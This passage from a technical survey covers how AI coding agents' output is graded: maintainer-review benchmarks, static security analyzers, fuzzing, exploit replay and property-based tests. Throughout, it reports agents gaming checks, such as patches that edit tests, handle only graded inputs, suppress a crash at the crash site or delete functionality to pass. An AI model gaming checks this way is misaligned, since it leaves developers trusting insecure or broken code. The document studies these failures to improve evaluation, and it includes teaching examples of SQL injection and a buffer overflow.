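| 1.1, as listed beside 2.0 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% |
| 2.0 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% |

Cognition does not label the subset in its comparison of 1.1 with 2.0. It is probably Main, which Epoch AI uses for its headline figure. Even if it is, the rise from 34.3% to 54.6% reflects both better models and changed rules. The models also ran in different harnesses, which may explain part of the difference between any two models' scores.

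Cognition's own model, SWE-2, came third of eight on version 1.1 with 50.0%, and sixth on version 2.0 with 23.9%. Harder tasks may fully explain the drop, without SWE-2 having been fitted to the older tasks, because Kimi K3, an open model, fell slightly more, from 44.2% to 17.7%.

None of these scores estimates the share of ordinary patches that maintainers would merge, because Cognition chose the tasks for their difficulty. The launch results also don't separate patches that fail on correctness from patches that work but fail on quality. METR's study remains the better evidence on the size of the gap between passing tests and passing maintainer review.

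### ExpertCrowd-SWE: caps as well as zeros

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar benchmark from Toptal, a company with a network of freelance engineers. Its 100 tasks come from 87 open-source projects, and engineers who know the code wrote each task and its grader. The tasks are large. The median reference solution changes 471 lines, while the median request has 148 words.

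A failed "blocker" has a milder effect in this benchmark than in FrontierCode. It caps the score below full credit, for example at 0.60, and only a failed gate reduces the score to zero. One gate requires the agent to leave the project's own tests unchanged. A patch that meets 90% of the criteria by weight but fails a blocker would score 0.60 under that cap and zero on FrontierCode.

The grader must also classify known patches correctly. It must score the reference solution 1 and the untouched code 0, so that an agent can't be rewarded for doing nothing, a problem Xu and colleagues encountered. For 30 tasks it must also reject deliberate cheats, such as patches that edit the tests or handle only the graded inputs, and for 35 tasks it must accept alternative valid solutions.

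Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, but the difference was not statistically significant. They earned full credit in only 26.6% and 23.4% of their runs, respectively. Across all seven models, failed blockers capped the score in 7.8% of runs, and failed gates reduced it to zero in 2.3%. On one task about canceling queued work, Claude Opus 5.5 scored zero in all five runs, while the much weaker DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 75.6%.

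Without the caps and gates, Claude Opus 5.5 would have gained only 3.7 points. That is far below METR's 24, but it doesn't mean the gap has closed, because Vrdoljak and colleagues grade almost entirely by running the code. Criteria judged by a model make up 0.85% of the benchmark's total weight, so a patch that works but is hard to read loses almost no points. The benchmark's claim to grade as a maintainer would is therefore much stronger for behavior than for code quality.

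### Reviewer disagreement and the choice of a target

As far as anyone has reported, the agents in these studies had not trained on the maintainers' verdicts or on these graders. The results are therefore useful as held-out measures, but we can't use them to predict what would happen if a developer used the same rubrics as a reward. In FrontierCode, one author and one agent look for ways to cheat on each task. A training run makes many more attempts and could find tricks that both missed.

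A more basic problem is that the human baseline leaves it unclear what an automated check should try to match. Maintainers rejected about a third of the patches that their own projects had merged. If they rejected patches at random, two maintainers reviewing the same human patch would agree only 56% of the time, whereas if the rejected patches really fell short of present standards, the two would always agree. METR had only one maintainer review each patch, so its results don't show which explanation is right.

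Some of the fault may lie with the merged code. In 80% of the tasks in FrontierCode 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, often because auditors found edge cases that the merged code handled badly. In one case, an auditing agent found a security vulnerability in the merged version. A check trained to predict past merge decisions would learn to approve such code.

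A written rubric replaces the variation between reviewers with one maintainer's preferences. An agent trained on the rubric would learn those preferences even if most other maintainers didn't share them. Blockers are safest for conditions that several maintainers independently agree on, such as not breaking existing features, while matters of taste can be given small weights.

METR's progress ratings also support using a graded score instead of a yes-or-no verdict. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, but on average they rated them about 90% of the way to being mergeable.

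## Accuracy studies of static security analyzers on model-written code

Maintainers sometimes merge insecure code, as one FrontierCode task showed, so many teams also run a static analyzer on every change. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups measured how often analyzers are right about model-written code by comparing the analyzers' findings with expert labels, security tests and working attacks.

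### Pattern rules and data-flow analysis

Suppose an agent adds a search function to the invoice service:

```python
def find_invoices():
    name = request.args["customer"]
    query = "SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE customer = '" + name + "'"
    return db.query(query)
```

The function is vulnerable to SQL injection because it pastes the user's input directly into a database command. A user who types `' OR '1'='1` makes the condition true for every row and gets every customer's invoices.

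Bandit, an analyzer for Python, parses the program into a syntax tree, in which every call, assignment and string is a node. Small plugins inspect the nodes. One flags text that resembles a database command and is joined to a variable, as in the third line of the function. Semgrep, which covers many languages, uses rules that look like the code they should match, with placeholders for the parts that vary. Simple rules like these run quickly but don't establish where `name` came from. The Bandit rule would produce the same finding if the program had set `name` to a fixed value that no user could change.

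More advanced analyzers such as CodeQL, as Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) explain in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, store the code in a relational database and follow data from one function to another. This is known as taint analysis. For the search function, it works roughly as follows:

1. The analyzer marks `request.args["customer"]` as tainted, because it is on a list of sources.
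2. It passes the mark on to everything computed from that value, first `name` and then `query`.
3. It removes the mark if the value goes through a sanitizing function, which makes the input harmless. Converting an invoice number to an integer would do this. (Sanitizing functions are unrelated to the sanitizers that stop a running program.)
4. It reports a finding if a marked value reaches a sink, here the command given to `db.query`.

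The usual fix is to put a question mark in the command and pass `name` as a separate argument. The database then never interprets the user's text as part of the command, and the analyzer no longer reports the finding because that argument isn't a sink.

An analyzer can lose track of a tainted value as it follows the value through the code. *Position* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026), a critique of research on secure code generation, gives the example of a function that decodes a login token and loads it with `pickle`, a Python format that can run code when loaded. CodeQL reported nothing because it lost the tainted value at an error-handling block. Bandit flagged the function because its rule looks only for the dangerous call.

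Neither method helps much with the missing ownership check in `get_invoice`. The trace ends in a correctly written query, and there is no dangerous call for a pattern to match. Rahman, Akil and colleagues (2026), in *SPLASH*, describe missing protections like this as the dominant kind of security flaw in working model-written programs. Their other examples include a password hashed without a salt, the random value that makes identical passwords produce different hashes.

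### How to read an empty report

Recall is the share of vulnerable programs that an analyzer flags. Precision is the share of flagged programs that are vulnerable. The false-positive rate is the share of secure programs that the analyzer flags.

As an illustration with invented numbers, take 100 programs of which 40 are vulnerable, and an analyzer with a recall of 50% and a false-positive rate of 10%:

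| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Secure | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Total | 26 | 74 | 100 |

Of the 74 unflagged programs, 20 are vulnerable, so an empty report lowers the estimated risk from 40% to about 27%. Precision is 77%, so most findings are worth a developer's time.

A larger share of an analyzer's findings are false when the model writes safer code. In tests on just 80 tasks, Rahman and colleagues found that only 6% of working programs from Claude Opus 5 and 8% from GPT-5.6 Sol failed the security tests. At a 6% failure rate, the same analyzer would correctly flag 3 programs in 100 and wrongly flag about 9, so roughly three in four findings would be false.

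### Measured recall and precision

*Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) compares CodeQL and Semgrep with human labels on 1,080 Python samples. GPT-4o wrote the samples for 108 tasks, each aimed at one of the 25 weakness types that MITRE ranks as most dangerous. One trained reviewer read every sample and a second read a tenth of them, and their agreement was very high. They judged 39% of the samples vulnerable.

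Semgrep often passed vulnerable samples, even though the share it passed (60%) was close to the share that was secure (61%). Its recall was 54% and its precision 52%, so about 30% of the samples it passed were vulnerable. CodeQL flagged fewer samples and had higher precision, but about 32% of the samples it passed were vulnerable. The reviewers looked only for each task's target weakness, so some apparent false positives may be real flaws of another type.

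Rahman and colleagues ran four analyzers (Bandit, Semgrep, Cppcheck and Flawfinder) on programs that 12 models had written for 899 tasks, mostly in Python with some C and C++. Of 38,774 working programs, 14,495 failed a security test. The analyzers produced a finding of the relevant type on 15% of these insecure programs and on 12% of the secure ones. Because these rates are so close, the absence of such a finding lowers the chance that a program is insecure only from 37.4% to 36.6%.

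Lunghi and colleagues tested Semgrep and Bandit on code that two Qwen2.5 models and DeepSeek-V4.1-flash wrote for three sets of Python tasks. They judged whether the code was secure by attacking the running programs for BaxBench, running security tests for SecEvalPlus, and using a language model as the judge for RiskyPy.

| Study and standard of comparison | Share vulnerable | Analyzers | Recall | Precision |
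|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firouzi and Ghafari, human labels | 39% | CodeQL | 34% | 67% |
| Firouzi and Ghafari, human labels | 39% | Semgrep | 54% | 52% |
| Rahman and colleagues, security tests | 37% | Four together | 15% | about 43% |
| Lunghi and colleagues, SecEvalPlus | 62–87% | Semgrep, Bandit | 4–6% | 75–83% |
| Lunghi and colleagues, BaxBench | 41–61% | Semgrep, Bandit | 32–42% | 39–68% |
| Lunghi and colleagues, RiskyPy | 46–58% | Semgrep, Bandit | 80–94% | 48–61% |

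All rows except those of Firouzi and Ghafari cover only working programs. The BaxBench row leaves out one model that produced 12 working programs. The 43% follows from the rates Rahman and colleagues report.

Precision has to be compared with the share of programs that are vulnerable, because flagging programs at random would give a precision equal to that share. CodeQL's 67% precision is informative because 39% of the programs were vulnerable. The 75–83% precision on SecEvalPlus is much less informative, since most of the programs there are insecure. For DeepSeek's programs on BaxBench, precision was 38.6% and 41.0% of all working programs were exploitable, so a finding did not help predict whether an attack would succeed.

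Recall ranges from 4% to 94% mainly because the task sets contain different weaknesses. RiskyPy includes only tasks for which an analyzer had flagged a model's solution, which makes high recall almost automatic. Many SecEvalPlus tasks target weaknesses that have no recognizable pattern. Rahman and colleagues point out that the security tests also sometimes enforce a limit that the task description never mentions, which an analyzer could hardly be expected to catch. The 54% and 34% from human labels are probably the fairest figures for ordinary security-sensitive Python, though they come from one older model.

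There is less evidence for other languages. *The Illusion of Safety* (2026) compared C++ programs written by models and by people, and found that the models' code triggered run-time sanitizers 3.6 times as often. Yet the static analyzer Cppcheck flagged both groups at similar rates, and another analyzer, clang-tidy, gave the opposite result, flagging 59.2% of the human programs but only 28–34% of the models'.

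### Which weaknesses analyzers find

Analyzers do best with dangerous calls that are visible in the code. In Python, these include `eval` (which runs text as code), loading data with `pickle`, shell commands passed as a single string, and the standard XML parser. Such patterns dominate RiskyPy, where recall was highest. Even there, the judging model classified 39–52% of the flagged working programs as secure. A rule that matches `eval` can't determine whether an attacker controls its input.

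In *SecDrift*, Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran (2026) had six models write Python for nine tasks, each designed around one weakness, and ran Bandit and Semgrep on the results. All the findings came from three tasks, which involved unsafe loading of data, shell commands and file paths. The researchers then read 15 programs from each of the six tasks with no findings.

| Weakness | Vulnerable programs out of 15, none flagged |
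|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 14 |
| Weak cryptography | 7 |
| Weak randomness | 2 |
| SQL injection | 1 |
| Unchecked certificates | 0 |
| Passwords written into the code | 0 |

Cross-site scripting means that a page includes a user's text in a form that can run as a script in another visitor's browser. Most of the reviewers' 15 initial disagreements concerned this weakness and cryptography, so the counts for these two depend partly on judgment. The sample covers only tasks without findings, so the total of 24 vulnerable programs in 90 isn't an overall miss rate. In the last two rows, the lack of findings reflected safe code.

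In *Beyond Static Guarantees*, Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026) ran Bandit and Semgrep on 1,355 Python files, and 654 passed without a finding. A language model then looked for weaknesses in those 654 files and tried to exploit them. It confirmed at least one weakness in 83 of them (12.7%). Six of the confirmed cases were missing authorization and nine were weak password hashing. Neither analyzer had reported either type anywhere in the collection.

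The 12.7% figure is a poor estimate for agents' code because the same small model proposed and confirmed the weaknesses, and 106 of the 120 confirmed cases came from RedCode, a set of deliberately risky test programs. The six authorization cases do fit the explanation that a missing check leaves a static analyzer no code to match.

### Building, training and grading with one analyzer

Researchers often treat analyzer results as ground truth. Firouzi and Ghafari list nine studies from 2025 that evaluated model-written code. Eight used static analyzers, four of them without any manual inspection. Analyzers also help produce training data. HexaCoder, which Tessa and colleagues criticize, uses CodeQL to help generate examples of secure code for training. In *LLMVul* (2026), a dataset of model-written C and C++ functions, each function's label depends on a vote among three analyzers.

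Using one analyzer at every stage inflates the result in three ways. If researchers build the test set from tasks the analyzer flags, they leave out the weaknesses it can't detect. If they then train a model to avoid the analyzer's findings, the model can learn either to write secure code or to write flaws the analyzer misses. If they also grade with the same analyzer, they count code as secure when the analyzer misses its flaws.

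Suppose, using the invented numbers above, that training removes all 26 flagged programs and keeps the others in proportion, as in the earlier theoretical example. The analyzer's score then rises 26 points, from 74% to 100%, while the share of secure programs rises only 13 points, from 60% to 73%.

Lunghi and colleagues measured such a gap on RiskyPy. They tested four methods that pass findings to a model so that it can avoid or repair the flagged code, each with three models. All 12 combinations significantly raised the share of programs that worked and had no analyzer findings, by 12 to 48 points. When the separate judging model assessed security instead, only 2 of the 12 significantly raised the share of working, secure programs. That judge is imprecise. Its verdicts matched those of each of two human experts on under three-quarters of a sample, although the experts agreed with each other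 even less often. But noise alone probably does not explain the result, because the share of working, secure programs fell in 7 of the 12.

Grading with a different analyzer is only a partial remedy. Bandit and Semgrep have rules for many of the same patterns, so code that passes one often passes the other. In Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran's data, Semgrep flagged nothing that Bandit had missed. Other analyzers disagree so much that the choice of grader can determine the result. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2025) reports security scores of 99% from CodeQL, 75% from Bandit and 65% from Bearer for the same generated code. An independent measure therefore has to use other evidence, such as security tests, attacks or expert labels.

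### Code without findings that doesn't work

Because a program that does nothing has no findings, a score that only counts findings can reward code that fails its task.

Tessa and colleagues cite SVEN, a method that steers a model toward secure code with small trained additions to its input. A later evaluation rated 71.91% of its output secure, but only 29.14% both secure and working. Similarly, one feedback method that Lunghi and colleagues tested cut the share of flagged programs from 74.0% to 1.4% for the smaller Qwen model, but more than half of all the resulting programs were unflagged and broken.

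Testing a program's security by attacking it can still make a broken program look safe. The BaxBench tasks require a server that accepts connections from outside its container, but Semgrep has a rule against the setting that allows this. If a model changes the setting in response to the finding, the server accepts connections only from inside the container. The attacks then fail along with the functional tests, so the program appears safer. Counting a program as secure only if it also passes the functional tests prevents this error.

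### What combining tools recovers

Analyzers can be useful despite low recall. In Pourleyli and colleagues' study, Bandit and Semgrep took 77 seconds for all 1,355 files, while the model-based stages took more than 28 hours. An analyzer normally gives the same findings each time if its version and rules don't change, and each finding includes a line and a rule. For a call such as `pickle.loads` on a user's data, the line and rule may be all the information a developer needs.

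The studies also did not use the analyzers to their full capability. Lunghi and colleagues ran a general set of 225 Semgrep rules without adapting it, and most of the tasks in these studies fit in a single file, so CodeQL's ability to trace data across a project was of little use. A team that requires all invoice queries to go through `get_owned_invoice` could write a rule to enforce that, but none of the studies measured how much such project-specific rules would help.

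Running a second general analyzer added little in Firouzi and Ghafari's data. CodeQL and Semgrep both flagged 30% of the vulnerable samples, which implies that together they found about 58%, only 4 points more than Semgrep alone. If their misses had been independent, they would have found about 70%. Counting only the samples that both flag raises precision to 76% but lowers recall to 30%. *How Safe Are AI-Generated Patches?* (2025), a study of SWE-bench patches, used a majority vote of three analyzers and found that the vote had discarded some relevant warnings.

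A language model can supply different evidence. Rahman and colleagues give a finished program to an auditor model under two instructions, one to revise it for security and one to revise it for style. For each token, or small piece of text, they calculate how probable the model considers it that the revised version keeps the original code. They call the difference audit pressure:

audit pressure = log(probability in the style review) − log(probability in the security review)

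In one program that ran a user's input through `eval`, the token after `eval` had a probability of 51% in the style review and under 1% in the security review. Pressure was high there because the auditor would have inserted a safer way to read the input. When a check is missing, pressure appears where the auditor would have added it, so the method can find the omission even without a dangerous call to match.

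Rahman and colleagues compared the methods on a sample of 148 tasks, with the false-positive rate fixed at 12%. The analyzers alone flagged 18% of the insecure programs, and audit pressure alone flagged 32%. Used together, they flagged 37% and missed the other 63%.

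## Accuracy studies of fuzzing, sanitizers and exploit replay

A static analyzer estimates what a program would do, and it misses many flaws. Fuzzing and exploit replay run the program. If an input makes it crash, or an attack retrieves another customer's data, the flaw is almost certainly real, so false positives are rare. A pass is harder to interpret, since the program may still have flaws that no input or attack triggered.

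### How a fuzzer finds an out-of-bounds write

Suppose the invoice service prints each customer's logo, and an image library written in C reads the uploaded file. In simplified form:

```c
void read_header(Image *img, const uint8_t *file) {
    img->colors = file[0];              // any value from 0 to 255
}

void read_palette(Image *img, const uint8_t *file) {
    img->palette = malloc(16);          // room for 16 colors
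    for (int i = 0; i < img->colors; i++)
        img->palette[i] = file[1 + i];
}
```

If the first byte of the file is 17 or more, the loop writes past the end of the 16 bytes the program reserved. The extra bytes overwrite whatever lies next in memory. The program may keep running normally, crash much later or, if an attacker chose the bytes well, run the attacker's code.

To fuzz the library, a developer writes a fuzzing harness, a small program that passes a file to these functions. A coverage-guided fuzzer then repeats a loop:

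1. It picks a file from its corpus, a collection that starts with a few sample images.
2. It changes the file at random, for instance by flipping bits or splicing in part of another file.
3. It runs the harness on the new file and records which branches of the code execute.
4. If the file reached a branch that no earlier file had reached, the fuzzer adds it to the corpus.
5. If the program crashes, the fuzzer saves the file.

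The fourth step lets the fuzzer make progress in stages. Suppose an image file must begin with the letters LOGO, and the library checks them one at a time. A random guess at all four bytes succeeds about once in 4.3 billion attempts. But a file with the right first letter reaches a new branch, so the fuzzer keeps it and then only has to find the second letter. At roughly 256 guesses per letter, about a thousand guesses are enough.

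Many out-of-bounds writes don't crash the program. AddressSanitizer, a compiler option, adds a check before every memory access and surrounds each reserved block of memory with a forbidden zone. When the program tries to write the seventeenth color into the zone after the palette, the sanitizer stops it and prints the kind of error, the line of code and the crash stack, which is the chain of function calls leading to the error. It also detects the use of memory that the program has already released. It can miss a write that jumps over the forbidden zone into another block in use, and it doesn't detect other errors, such as a sum too large for its number type, which need a different sanitizer.

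### Replaying the crash against a repair

An agent now receives the saved file and the sanitizer's report and has to repair the library. In the simplest form of exploit replay, the grading program applies the agent's patch, compiles the library and runs it on the saved file. The patch passes if the sanitizer reports no error.

The sanitizer's report identifies the line in `read_palette`, so the agent may add a limit there that stops the loop after 16 colors. This patch passes, but `img->colors` still holds the false value, say 200. If another function uses that value to fill a second 16-byte block with transparency data, an image with transparency still causes an out-of-bounds write. The agent could also pass by deleting the loop, which would leave every logo without colors. A proper repair rejects the file in `read_header`, where the false value enters the program, but it gets the same verdict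 as the other two patches.

Java prevents out-of-bounds writes by itself, so a known attack on a Java program is usually written as a test that fails on the vulnerable version and passes on the repaired one. *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (Garg, Degiovanni and colleagues, 2025) used such tests to grade repairs of 15 real vulnerabilities and 41 artificial variants. One variant should check a web address for "..", which could lead outside the permitted folder, but it checks the wrong variable. Someone skimming the code would see a check in place, but the replayed attack still succeeds.

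### PatchBench: fuzzing around the original flaw

*PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how many patches pass a replay without properly repairing the program. It began with SEC-bench, an older benchmark that replays only the original crash input. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% of the SEC-bench tasks, but 22% of its patches were near copies of the developers' published fixes, and 81% changed a function on the crash stack, where a crash is easiest to suppress.

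PatchBench has 213 tasks from 32 C and C++ projects. Shen and colleagues chose flaws whose fix lies outside the functions on the crash stack. They moved each flaw into a newer version of its project and rewrote the code around it, so that a memorized patch would no longer fit. They also prepared a reference patch by hand for each task.

Shen and colleagues fuzzed each vulnerable program in two ten-minute stages to obtain more inputs. The first stage followed the path of the original crash and then diverged at selected branches, which produced a median of 33 further crash inputs per flaw. The second was ordinary fuzzing and produced a median of 4. They then ran every input on both the vulnerable program and the reference version. Inputs that crashed only the vulnerable program were used as attacks that a patch must withstand. Inputs that caused no error in either version were used to test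 normal behavior. On these, the patched program must produce the same output as the reference, and it must also pass the project's own tests.

The table gives the share of tasks on which each agent's patch passed. OpenHands is an open-source agent that works with different models, and Atlantis won a 2025 competition for automatic repair.

| Agent | Original crash input | All crash inputs | All checks |
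|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| Atlantis | 92.0% | 70.9% | 48.4% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 44.1% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |
| Average of all 11 agents | 83.1% | 65.9% | 45.3% |

On average, the pass rate is 38 points higher on the original crash input than on the full set of checks. About 17 of those points come from patches that fail on another crash input, and about 21 from patches that pass every crash input but change what the program does. The agents could run the original crash input for feedback while they worked, but the fuzzed inputs were held out to measure the result. Using the full set of checks also changes how the agents rank. GPT-5 is far ahead of Gemini 3.5 Flash on the original input but slightly behind it on all checks.

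Of the Codex patches that stopped the original crash but still failed, 41 of 81 were local guards like the limit in `read_palette`. In another task, an agent built for security repair removed an overflow by deleting a whole block of code that extracted data about encrypted connections.

An agent's SEC-bench patch for mruby, a small implementation of the Ruby language, turned a crash into a silent error. mruby packs the arguments of a function call into an array once there are 15 of them. Because of a wrong constant in the compiler, one kind of call skipped this step, and the interpreter then read an ordinary value as if it were that array. The agent added a check at the point of the crash that the value is an array, but did not fix the compiler. If the value is a different array, the check passes and the interpreter uses the wrong arguments without reporting an error.

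A developer's change can also pass a replay without repairing anything. PatchBench draws its flaws from ARVO, a collection of reproducible vulnerabilities. In ARVO's task 11498, the recorded fix for a buffer overflow in the graphics library Skia deletes a compile-time setting. This changes the width of one data type and therefore the format in which the fuzzing harness reads its input. If a field took up four bytes instead of one, for example, the harness would interpret every later byte differently. The saved file no longer triggers the overflow, but the flaw is still there. The change passed the usual test for a fix, which is that the crash occurs before the change and not after it. A new fuzzing run could find the overflow again because it would generate files in the new format.

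PatchBench's verdicts seem fairly accurate. Shen and colleagues inspected the 18 Codex patches that failed only the comparison of outputs, and all 18 were wrong. But about 7% of the accepted patches from Codex and Atlantis only partly repaired the cause. Counting those as failures would lower Codex's score from 59% to about 55%. The scores are for flaws whose cause is hard to locate, so agents would probably do better on an ordinary mix of flaws.

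### Patch rules in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

Atlantis won the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025. In the final, seven teams' systems spent about 143 hours searching C and Java projects for vulnerabilities and repairing them without human help. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analyzed the results in *SoK*. The organizers wrote most of the 63 scored vulnerabilities themselves so that models could not have memorized the fixes.

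*All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (Sheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025), written by members of a finalist team, describes the competition's rules. A valid patch had to compile, pass the project's regression tests and stop every known crash input for that vulnerability, including those that other teams had found. A patch that stopped only the team's own crash input would therefore fail if another team had triggered the same flaw differently. According to *PatchIsland* (2026), the organizers also reviewed submitted patches by hand after the competition.

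That review matters because automatic rules accept many wrong patches. Zhang and colleagues ran two general patching agents on the 63 vulnerabilities, and experts examined the patches that compiled, stopped the crash and passed the functional tests. Of these patches, 20 of the 53 from Claude Code (38%) and 26 of the 57 from a simpler agent (46%) were wrong. Some set a fixed limit on the number of iterations instead of repairing an infinite loop. One patch for an archive program rewrote relative links as absolute paths, when it should only have checked that they stayed inside the target folder.

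The best systems in the competition did better. Between 16% and 21% of the patches from the top two finalists were incorrect. A third team had no incorrect patches. It fuzzed each patched project for five minutes before submitting, but it also filtered its patches strictly and worked on a different mix of challenges, so the fuzzing may not fully explain this result.

The 38% for Claude Code came from models available in early or mid-2025. On PatchBench, 39% of the Codex patches that stopped the original crash failed a later check. These figures suggest that replaying one crash is still a poor final test of a patch, even when a much stronger model wrote it. They don't mean that agents stopped improving, because PatchBench selected harder flaws and the two studies checked patches differently.

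### What a run without crashes proves

Zhang and colleagues also measured how many of the 63 vulnerabilities ordinary fuzzing finds. They fuzzed each relevant harness three times, on 16 processor cores for up to six hours each time. The fuzzer found 30 of the 40 vulnerabilities in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. Java programs often need highly structured input, such as valid XML, and many of the Java vulnerabilities caused a timeout or used up memory, which fuzzers handle badly. Six of the seven finalists each found between 7 and 16 vulnerabilities that this fuzzing had missed. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of that advantage to language models, which can read the code and construct, for example, an input that is still valid after decompression.

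For a single program, statistics give a limited guarantee. Suppose a fuzzer draws ten million inputs independently and none causes a crash. Let p be the probability that an input drawn in this way causes one. The probability of ten million runs without a crash is

(1 − p)^10,000,000 ≈ e^(−10,000,000 p).

This equals 5% when 10,000,000 p = ln 20, or about 3.0. The run therefore shows with 95% confidence that p is below about 3 in 10 million.

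A coverage-guided fuzzer doesn't strictly meet the assumption of independence, because it builds new inputs from ones it has kept. A more serious limitation is that p applies only to inputs drawn by the fuzzer. Suppose the image library crashes only when a 32-bit number in the file has one particular value, and the fuzzer draws that number at random. Then p is about 1 in 4.3 billion, well within the bound, and ten million inputs have only a 0.2% chance of including one that triggers the crash, while an attacker who has read the code needs only one attempt.

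### Benchmarks that attack newly written code

Newly written code usually has no earlier crash to replay, so benchmark authors prepare the attacks in advance. *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) combines 28 descriptions of small web services with 14 programming frameworks into 392 tasks. Security experts wrote attacks for each description and refined them by studying solutions from people and from a model. Some attacks only send requests to the running service, for instance to read a file outside the permitted folder. Others examine what the service has stored, such as by trying common passwords against its database.

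In early 2025, the best model wrote a working service in about 60% of tasks, and attacks succeeded against roughly half of all working services. No model wrote a service that both worked and resisted every attack in more than 35% of tasks. Vero and colleagues call this percentage an upper bound on security, since a successful attack proves that a service is insecure, but a service that resists every attack may still have vulnerabilities. In Lunghi and colleagues' 2026 experiments, which also used newer models, 41–61% of working BaxBench programs were still exploitable.

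The SusVibes benchmark, from *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), tests agents on existing projects instead. Its 186 tasks come from features that human programmers first wrote insecurely and later repaired. The benchmark's construction program removes the feature, and the agent has to write it again from a description that doesn't mention the risk. Most of the security tests come from the historical repair. A task is valid only if the insecure version passes the functional tests and fails the security tests, while the repaired version passes both. Reviewers rewrote security tests that depended on details of the original repair, so that a different but equally secure solution could pass.

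SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet had the highest functional score. It produced working code in 57.0% of tasks, but the code was both working and secure in only 11.8%. In one task, it wrote a function that checks passwords for the web framework Django. If an account had no usable password, the function returned immediately, without the dummy calculation that keeps response times equal. An attacker could measure the difference and learn which usernames exist. Telling the agent exactly which type of weakness to avoid raised the share of tasks with working and secure code only to 15.1%.

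Kadam reran SusVibes in 2026 and found that frontier agents wrote working but insecure code in about 40% of tasks. The corresponding figure for the agent with Claude 4 Sonnet is 45%. Both figures are shares of all tasks, so the percentage can stay almost level even if agents solve more tasks and a larger share of their working code is secure. Kadam also found that security rises with capability across 13 current models and several benchmarks.

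CWEval also runs code to test both function and security, but its tasks are much smaller, at about 10 lines in a single file compared with an average of 175 lines in SusVibes. Each task targets one of 31 weakness types. Small tasks make it easier to see which weakness caused a failure, but they don't test whether an agent finds and follows the security rules of a large project. Kadam uses CWEval and BaxBench as held-out measures for techniques that rely on a static analyzer.

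These benchmarks count a program as secure only if it also works, since an attack on a missing feature always fails. The ranking of models can depend on whether the secure programs are counted as a share of solved tasks or of all tasks. With SWE-agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote secure code in 36% of the SusVibes tasks it solved, compared with 21% for Claude 4 Sonnet. But Gemini solved fewer tasks, so it delivered secure, working code in only 6.5% of the total, against Claude's 11.8%. Because Gemini might have looked safer by solving only the easier tasks, Zhao and colleagues also compared the models on tasks that all of them had solved. Averaged over three agent frameworks, Gemini still led, at 30.4% to 18.3%. The share of all tasks is the better guide for someone who needs finished software, while the comparison on shared tasks is a better measure of how carefully a model writes code.

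### Flaws without an oracle, and the cost of attacks

Every dynamic check depends on an oracle, a rule that decides whether a run went wrong. A sanitizer is an oracle for memory errors, so it misses the flaw in the invoice endpoint, which returns another customer's invoice without causing a memory error. Finding that flaw requires a test that requests another customer's invoice and fails if the endpoint returns it. The Django flaw is harder to find because every response is correct and only the timing leaks information.

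Fuzzing also can't find a flaw in code that it doesn't reach. Five projects in the AI Cyber Challenge had no fuzzing harness, and the organizers left them out of the scoring. In a PDF library, a recurring timeout near the start of the program prevented the fuzzer from reaching two flaws behind it. Prepared attacks have a similar limit. BaxBench tests an average of 3.3 weakness types per service, and a program that withstands these tests may still fall to an attack that the benchmark doesn't include.

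These checks use far more computing time than static analysis. Zhang and colleagues' fuzzing took 8,906 processor-hours for 63 vulnerabilities, whereas Bandit and Semgrep took 77 seconds for Pourleyli and colleagues' 1,355 files. In the competition, the 47 compiled harnesses for the network analyzer Wireshark needed about a terabyte of disk space. Twenty minutes of fuzzing per task, as in PatchBench, is practical for a benchmark but slow as feedback after every edit.

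Expert time is harder to reduce. Manually reviewing the patches in Zhang and colleagues' experiment took a person-week for each of the two agents. Attacks take less expert time per program when they can be reused. BaxBench's attacks rely only on a service's public interface and, where necessary, its stored data, so experts could write one set for each service description and use it in all 14 frameworks.

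## Accuracy studies of property-based tests and formal specifications

Property-based tests and formal specifications check a program's behavior against a rule written for that program, so unlike sanitizers, they can detect when it runs normally but computes the wrong result. Their verdicts depend on the rule, and models now write many of these rules as well as the code.

### How a property-based test works

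Suppose an agent writes a function, `sort_items`, that puts a list of numbers in order. With Hypothesis, a Python library for property-based testing, a test of it might look like this:

```python
@given(st.lists(st.integers()))
def test_sort(items):
    result = sort_items(items)
    for a, b in zip(result, result[1:]):
        assert a <= b
```

The generator in the first line draws 100 lists of whole numbers by default, including empty lists and lists with repeated or negative numbers. The last two lines check the property that no number is larger than the one after it. When a list fails, Hypothesis shrinks it by trying smaller and simpler lists and keeping those that still fail. The programmer might then see a list of two numbers instead of forty.

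A function that ignores its input and returns an empty list passes this test, because an empty list has nothing out of order. The test needs a second property:

```python
    assert Counter(result) == Counter(items)
```

`Counter` counts how often each number occurs, so the result must now contain each number as many times as the input does. The function that always returns an empty list fails this test, and Hypothesis would probably shrink the failing input to `[0]`. For a function that drops repeated numbers, it would shrink the input to `[0, 0]`.

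A property-based test can also produce false positives if it asserts a property the function doesn't guarantee, or if its generator draws inputs the function doesn't accept. In one model-written test of Python's type for time intervals, the generator could draw any number of days, although the type raises an error when the number is too large.

### How good model-written properties are

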